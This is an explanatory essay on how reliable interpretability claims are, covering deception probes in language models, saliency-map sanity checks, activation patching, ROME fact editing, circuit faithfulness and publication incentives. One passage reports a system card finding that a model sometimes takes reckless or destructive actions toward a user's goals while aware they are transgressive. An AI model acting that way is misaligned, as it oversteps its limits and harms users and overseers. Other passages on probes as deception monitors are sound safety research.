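# Publication incentives and the reliability of safety-relevant interpretability claims

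## Interpretability claims and how they are published

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Engineers choose a training process that adjusts a network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its outputs are good enough. Nobody writes out the procedure that the network follows, and its developers cannot read its weights the way a programmer reads code.

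A network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. An interpretability claim is a statement about what a network represents or computes internally, which a researcher infers from the weights or activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 authors from AI companies, universities and non-profits, sets a practical standard for understanding a network: knowing its mechanisms should let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

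The same review describes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the network's parts and try to find out what each one does. A part may be a circuit, meaning a small portion of the network that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. In concept-based work, researchers start with a human concept, such as deception, and look for something in the network that corresponds to it. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations.

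A claim matters for safety when someone might train, release or restrict a model because of it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect cyber-offensive prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that the company can block misuse. Such probes take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations they use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a safety document, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. The use of such evidence is growing. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including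 methods to catch misaligned behaviour in training and deployment. One reason was a worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less and less of what they compute.

### From activations to a sentence

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model carries some internal trace of lying. The researcher asks the model whether simple factual statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", are true. The prompt tells the model to answer honestly in half the runs and to lie in the other half. In each run, the researcher records the activations at the last position before the model produces "True" or "False". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) measures activations at this position and fits a separate linear classifier at every layer.

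Each run now yields a list of activations, *x*, and a label, honest or deceptive. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(deceptive) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. In a layer with only two activations, for example, honest answers might cluster around (1, 4) and lies around (3, 4). A probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −4 then gives a typical honest answer a total of −2, which is a 12% probability of deception, and a typical lie a total of 2, which is an 88% probability. The weights *w* form an arrow in the space of activations, which in this example points along the first axis. This arrow is the "direction" in "this direction encodes deception". In a real model it has thousands of entries,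 but the arithmetic is the same.

If the probe labels 95 of 100 new answers correctly, the researcher may report a measured accuracy of 95% at separating lies from honest answers on these statements. Writing "This direction encodes deception" makes an interpretability claim, which many readers will take to mean that the model has an internal variable for deception and uses it when lying. The experiment does not establish this, because every lie in the data followed an instruction to lie, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that instruction.

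In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions of the larger models with reasoning training. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and looked for another in what remained. They reported between 20 and nearly 100 linear directions that "encode deception", depending on the model, which makes it hard to say what is special about any one of them.

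Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the theory of causal inference to explain which claims each kind of evidence supports. In their example, if activations at one layer predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. One method is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input. If the refusal rate changes, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. The researcher still can't conclude that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Counterfactual claims, about what the model would have done on a particular prompt had its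 activations been different, need even more evidence.

In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. This measures loose wording and is only weak evidence of how many findings are false. The result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may only be a convention of the field, and some of the annotators were language models. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

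### How a claim can fail

Someone who tries to check the deception probe may find that the code does not run, for example because a software library has changed or a file is missing. The claim could still be true, but nobody can check it easily.

The code may also run but return a different number, perhaps 80% where the paper reported 95%. The cause might be a bug, an undocumented step in preparing the data, or a lucky random seed in the original run. A reproduction gets a paper's result again using the same data and method, and usually the same code. A successful reproduction is only limited evidence that the result is correct, because rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it. Rewriting the experiment from scratch takes far longer but is more likely to expose them.

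A replication tests the same claim with new data, another model or a fresh implementation, and the effect may not hold. For example, Google's researchers trained probes for Gemini on short inputs, and the probes failed on long ones, which are common in real use. A result is fragile if it disappears or shrinks greatly under a reasonable change of data, model, metric or baseline. How much this matters depends on the claim. A probe that works only on short prompts can support a claim about short prompts, but it would be a poor safeguard for a public product.

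The hardest failure to notice is a correct result that does not support the claim drawn from it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in an existing truth probe, using Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

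The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, in a stricter test that ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. The shared features also did not control whether the model answered honestly. In one test, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's answers became no more accurate. The probe detects something real, but much of what it detects has little influence on the answer.

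*Rift* (2026) reports a similar gap from a cruder test. A direction in the activations separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen lie had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Yet adding the direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it never restored the truth in eight attempts. Eight attempts on a small model are thin evidence, and earlier work found that such interventions did change truthfulness.

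A probe can be useful even if it has only been shown to correlate with deception. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a monitor that flags both the recognition of deception and the mechanisms that cause it will still catch those mechanisms. A dependable correlation may be enough for an alarm that prompts a human to look closer. But a developer arguing that a model is safe because its deception mechanism is inactive also needs to show that the probe detects the mechanism that causes deception.

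Some claims are too vague to fail any of these tests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) revives an older criticism by Leavitt and Morcos that heatmaps and visualisations of network components often help researchers build intuitions without committing them to a claim that an experiment could refute.

### Two routes to publication

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences with fixed timetables, which fill the role of journals in most sciences. For its 2027 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) set a submission deadline of 16 September 2026 and scheduled decisions for 9 December. Reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. The main text of a submission may run to nine pages. Authors may add appendices of any length and are encouraged to submit code, but reviewers do not have to examine either, so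 a control experiment reported in an appendix may have no effect on the decision.

Reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) scored each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and gave an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. To earn an overall 5, "accept", a paper had to be technically solid and matter a great deal to one area of AI research or at least moderately to several. The description of an overall score of 1 mentions papers with "well-known results". These criteria favour claims that are both new and important. A careful study confirming that someone else's probe works as described would score well for soundness but might score lower on the rest.

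Conferences' written review criteria are less one-sided than critics sometimes suggest. ICML told its reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, to check whether empirical claims follow from the results, and to count new insight into existing methods as original. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, has a category for negative results, though the results must contradict a popularly held understanding. Experiments with the review process give some evidence of how reviewers apply such criteria in practice.

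Laboratories and independent researchers also publish on the web, through preprints, articles on their own sites and forum posts, often with no formal review beforehand. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its work on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the July edition of its notes there, the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. The team included some minor points that it expected never to turn into papers.

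No reviewer scores a web post, so the incentives are harder to identify. Web publication clearly favours speed. It also suits small or awkward findings that no conference would take, and work on a company's unreleased models, which outsiders could not repeat anyway. Authors seek readers' attention instead of acceptance, and a striking sentence with a good diagram probably attracts more attention than a list of controls. A laboratory writing about its own product also has an interest in how the findings look. On the other hand, critics can reply within days, and authors can say plainly how tentative a result is, as Anthropic's team did, though such a warning is easily lost when others quote the result.

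Many papers are both posted as preprints and submitted for peer review. ICLR allows preprints before or during review, so a claim can circulate for months before any reviewer assesses it, and even after the paper is rejected.

### Incentives or difficulty

Both routes give researchers reasons to prefer a striking claim, and publication bias and analytic flexibility could turn that preference into fragile results. Publication bias is the tendency for positive or striking results to be published more often than null ones. If ten groups look for a deception direction and only the two that find one write it up, the finding will look better supported than it is. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose data, layers, metrics and examples after seeing results. With 40 layers, three plausible token positions and five datasets, a researcher can choose among 600 possible probes, and the best will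 look better than a typical one even if nobody intends to mislead. Papers seldom report this search. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers who study circuits usually go through several rounds of guessing and testing, then present only the final description.

Interpretability might produce fragile results even when researchers have nothing to gain from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond. A routine statistical correction removes these false positives, but the paper attributes the main problem in AI interpretability to non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Many different probes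 may predict deception on the available data but disagree on other data. A network may also contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce a lie, so removing one does not prevent the lie. Some methods even return plausible explanations for a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights.

Publication incentives and the difficulty of the subject can both make interpretability claims unreliable. When a subject offers many plausible explanations, researchers have more analytic flexibility, and a publication system that favours striking claims will tend to select the most striking explanation. The two accounts lead to different expectations, however. If incentives are the main cause, failures should cluster in novel, positive claims, and quick checks that the original researchers could have run should expose them. If difficulty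 is the main cause, careful teams should fail too, the checks should be hard to design, and critics' findings should be about as fragile as the work they criticise. No study has yet isolated the effect of incentives on interpretability, so the evidence has to come from the histories of particular claims, including what the first researchers tested, what later researchers changed, and whether anyone could have known better at the time.

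## Saliency maps and the test with randomised networks

The longest of these histories concerns saliency maps, pictures marking the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. Researchers have used them on image classifiers since at least 2013, for instance to check whether a medical model relies on signs of disease or on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. Saliency maps belong to a wider family of methods, called feature attribution, that score each input feature's importance to one prediction.

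### From a gradient to a picture

An image classifier computes a score for each class it can assign, such as "bird" or "dog". If S(x) is the score for one class on image *x*, the simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score at every pixel *i*:

E_i(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

The gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in the pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "bird" score by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is about 3. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. Researchers then often drop the signs and show larger values as brighter pixels.

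Raw gradient maps are noisy, so researchers devised variants that give cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, from 2014, changes the backward pass at the network's ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative. At each of these units it throws away negative gradients and passes on only positive ones. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarse heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heatmap by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the real image:

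IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂S/∂x_i along the path from x′ to x)

A guided backpropagation map of a bird looks like a crisp drawing of the bird, and a reader who already knows that the right answer is "bird" will find it convincing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that saliency maps generally have no ground truth, so authors and reviewers could not compare a map with the correct one. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found that one in three papers on explainable AI relied entirely on anecdotal evidence and only one in five included a user study.

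### Destroying what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that uses a null model. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. They computed new maps at each step. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, and ran the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and items of clothing.

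In a separate test, the researchers randomly shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images this network did no better than chance. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how images relate to those labels.

The researchers compared maps by eye and with four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed with the signs of the scores and one without. They measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in them.

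The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially under randomisation. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test, because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. For an X-ray of a child's hand, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate bone age and one with completely random weights. Its maps did change when a network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in the image.

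The rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, if the signs were kept. But the maps remained similar when the signs were dropped, and a viewer could still make out the bird after several rounds of randomisation. This is because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

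### Why some maps look like edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and got pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They traced the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a patch of even sky, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. The pattern changes at the edge of a wing, and the gradient changes with it, so the map outlines the wing even if the network is untrained.

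*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a fuller explanation for guided backpropagation by analysing a small convolutional network with random weights. The filters that respond to an image patch are, on average, the ones whose weights resemble that patch. An ordinary gradient adds these filters up with positive and negative coefficients, which cancel into noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive coefficients, so the filters add up to an approximate copy of the patch. With enough filters, the map approaches the input image, whichever class the user asked about. The proof covers random networks, but Nie and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation maps hardly changed from one class to another in a trained network.

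### Replies to the test

The earliest reply came before the main paper and addressed a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that the result for Integrated Gradients came from two choices in the analysis. Dropping the signs of the scores treated evidence for a class and evidence against it as the same. Counting black pixels also inflated the correlation between the two networks' explanations, because with a black baseline every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero from any network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. The correlation fell to zero when they kept the signs, and to about 0.4 when they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, which is roughly what two random gradients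 multiplied by the same image would give. In response, the main paper reported results both with and without signs.

Yona and Greenfeld argued that the test's outcome depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed the test on this task. However, their evidence is mostly example pictures, the kind of evidence the original test was meant to replace.

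Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to both the similarity measure and the randomisation. Two maps of unrelated noise have almost no structural similarity, so a method that returned pure noise would get an excellent score. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so features that the lower layers do not respond to should stay unimportant in any accurate map. In some networks, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past a randomised layer, so the output changes little. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the image regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient. They still accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not as a way to rank methods.

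The result of the test can still depend on the choice of measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But their rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of image patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

These replies weaken the verdict on Integrated Gradients more than the one on guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights. Nie and colleagues explain guided backpropagation's failure without relying on any similarity score. Guided backpropagation may carry some information about a network on some tasks, but a user has no easy way to tell when it does.

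### An impossibility theorem

A map can depend on the weights and still not tell users what they want to know, which is often how the output would change if a feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about this question for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that divides credit among features by a rule from game theory.

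Suppose a loan model uses only income. It outputs 0.7 for an applicant who earns 40,000 and 0.2 at a baseline income of zero. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, 0.5. The attribution would be 0.5 whether the output was rising or falling with income at 40,000, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would help. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

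The theorem states that, for any test based only on such attributions, the guaranteed rate of correct detections plus the guaranteed rate of correct rejections cannot exceed 1, which is what a coin flip achieves. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user cares about, and that the possible models can vary freely outside that range. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it is reliable for sufficiently small changes. In the experiments, it and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau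 and colleagues recommend a direct alternative, which is to define the question, change the feature and run the model many times.

Later summaries tend to make the theorem sound broader than it is. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. They do not mention there that the result concerns complete and linear methods.

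### Attribution methods in 2025 and 2026

The randomisation test is now fairly routine. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies it to a new method for explaining image models and reports that the rank correlation falls from one to zero. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a supplementary check and cites the objections by Binder and colleagues. Other researchers have extended the idea to random baselines for sparse autoencoders.

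Newer experiments test attribution methods more strictly. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and the classifier learned to use it. In another, the watermark appeared equally often on both, so it could not help tell them apart. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in both cases. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in its measured importance, but its usefulness in training explained at most 3%. The methods included Integrated Gradients but not the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two that had passed in 2018. Clark and colleagues also dropped the signs of the scores, the choice that Sundararajan and Taly had criticised eight years earlier.

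Grad-CAM's inventors designed it for convolutional networks, but researchers now often apply it to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and have no equivalent of the convolutional layer that Grad-CAM uses. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that apply it this way and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted the method. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on Inception v3 in 2018, but that is little evidence that the adapted versions would pass.

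Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers abandoned the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation is rare in the available counts. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes counts for brain imaging from two broader reviews of explainable AI in medical and biomedical imaging. The counts are 23 uses of Grad-CAM and 2 of guided backpropagation from the 2021 review, and 9 and 1 from the 2023 review. Grad-CAM also appears in 57.4% of the user studies reviewed in *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024). None of these figures has a baseline from before 2018, and Grad-CAM may be more common because of other advantages. Some researchers still use guided backpropagation. *Soft-CAM* (2025) uses it as a comparison method and describes it as performing consistently well on retinal images.

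The same paper cites a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues as showing that Grad-CAM performs strongly at locating disease in chest X-rays. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites that benchmark as showing that all seven methods tested, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. Both descriptions can be true, but they would give a hospital very different impressions.

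### A cheap test that came late

Guided backpropagation fits the incentive account fairly well. Randomising weights requires no training and only a few extra runs on a network the researcher already has, yet the test came four years after the method. Nie and colleagues cite researchers who had already reported in 2016 and 2017 how little the maps changed with the class. Some of these were Grad-CAM's inventors, who still used guided backpropagation to sharpen their own pictures. But the delay may also have arisen because the test was not obvious at the time. Two of the three conference reviewers called this use of randomisation new.

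The case of Integrated Gradients fits the difficulty account better. The critics' result depended on signs and black pixels, and researchers still disagree about how to measure similarity. The replies also show that incentives can help. Sundararajan and Taly had helped invent Integrated Gradients, and several of Binder's co-authors had helped invent a rival method that scored poorly on the test, so they had reason to look for flaws in the test, and they found real ones.

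NeurIPS accepted the paper by Adebayo and colleagues as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers, which counts against the idea that leading conferences want only positive results. NIPS (2018), as the conference was then called, published mixed reviews alongside the paper. One reviewer rated it a 7 "because of novelty and potential impact" but would not have argued strongly against rejection, and suspected an error because the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation ones. Another rated it marginally below acceptance, partly because it lacked measurements that would have been easy to obtain. The third raised their rating to 8 after Adebayo and colleagues added more methods and some ImageNet results. The paper met the usual criteria for a striking contribution because it offered a general test and a surprising result about popular tools.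 A report that one published saliency map was unreliable would have offered much less novelty and impact.

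## Locating facts and circuits inside language models

Activation patching changes a network's internal activations, whereas a saliency map only scores its inputs, so patching should support stronger claims about which parts of the network produce its output. Researchers have used it to argue that a language model stores facts in particular layers, and that a particular set of components picks the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers have since re-examined both claims closely.

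Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of activations for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream.

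### Patching one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run they stored every activation. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer, which destroyed much of the information about the landmark. In the third run they added the noise again but put back the clean activation for one token at one layer, and let the later layers compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information the model needs for its answer. The effect is a difference between two probabilities:

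effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a similar prompt, in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, half of what the noise had removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information is. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring just one may have little effect.

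Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name.

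### Where a fact is and where an edit works

To test the hypothesis, they built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats one weight matrix *W* in an MLP as a memory that turns a key *k*, the activations for a subject, into a value *v*, the information that the layer adds about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a value *v* that produces "Paris" and then changes the matrix:

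W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C*, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur and keeps the change to other memories small.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new false answer more probable than the true one essentially every time, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues also tried edits at many layers and tokens, and found that they generalised best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where patching had shown large effects. They took this as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store the facts.

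If edits work by replacing a stored fact, they should work best in the layers where patching locates that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the effect of patching each layer. They then used ROME to overwrite the fact at each of nine layers and recorded how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved.

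The patching effect did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's default for the model tested, the correlation between the patching effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8%. Patching located many facts outside the range of layers that ROME and a related method normally edit, yet the edits still succeeded.

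A ceiling effect could explain some of this. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for patching to explain. But Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, yet patching still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added most in a task designed to resemble patching, where the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt.

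It was wrong to infer that a successful edit at some layer shows the fact was stored there, or that patching shows which layer to edit. ROME still edits facts, and the patching result still shows where information travels during a run. Hase and colleagues say the patching result helped reveal the role of MLPs at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. Later work has accepted that the two inferences fail. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model with a different architecture, cites this as a further reason to measure editing success at several places in the model.

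### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour in GPT-2 small, the completion of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

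They measured performance by the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two names. This difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This method, called mean ablation, removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about grammar. The circuit kept a difference of 3.10, or 87% of the original. Researchers call this percentage the circuit's faithfulness.

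The paper reports several results that complicate the account. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. This held for randomly chosen heads, but a search for bad cases found sets whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the fuller account.

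The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a failure. It relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse the model. With both names repeated, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of "John" caused no such problem. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

### One circuit, many scores

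Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the 87% depended on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Mean-ablating the connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the score to a median well over 100%. Replacing the averages with activations from a single unrelated sentence lowered the score, as did ablating at every token instead of only at those outside the circuit's description. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

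The circuit's score also depends on whether averaging or division comes first. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which here gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% for one prompt and 200% for the other, which average to 137.5%. On the real data, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores and showed large differences between prompts. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model hardly prefers either name, because the divisor is then close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

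A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, so it is not better than 87%. Some alternatives to Wang and colleagues' method would have lowered their score and others would have pushed it past 100%, so it would be wrong to say that they picked the most flattering one. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the choice of method in two other published circuits. They also compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two matched.

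Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices change what is being tested as well as the score. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation keeps that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. They showed this on tiny transformers compiled from known code, where the correct circuit is not in doubt. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had previously failed to recover it fully. One connection in the supposed correct circuit carried only token positions, which matter under zero ablation but not under the replacement method used in the search. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and searched over connections, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

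### Circuits from resampled data

Miller and colleagues mostly held the circuit fixed and changed the test. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether repeating the search would find the same circuit. They used a popular family of automatic methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and applied it to three tasks, including the one with names, in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. To estimate how much the results depended on the sample, they used a standard statistical technique called the bootstrap. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each.

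Researchers compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 25 connections that share 18 score 18/32, or about 0.56. The average across all models and tasks was 0.561. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.799. Part of the instability comes from the model, because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when computed exactly. The fast approximations add more noise.

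Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects. In one version of Llama, on a task about comparing years, seven settings produced seven different circuits. Six of them disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so by this measure they were about equally good. Yet one had 10 connections and another had 28, and their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. The difference in size doesn't fully explain the low overlap, since the index would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

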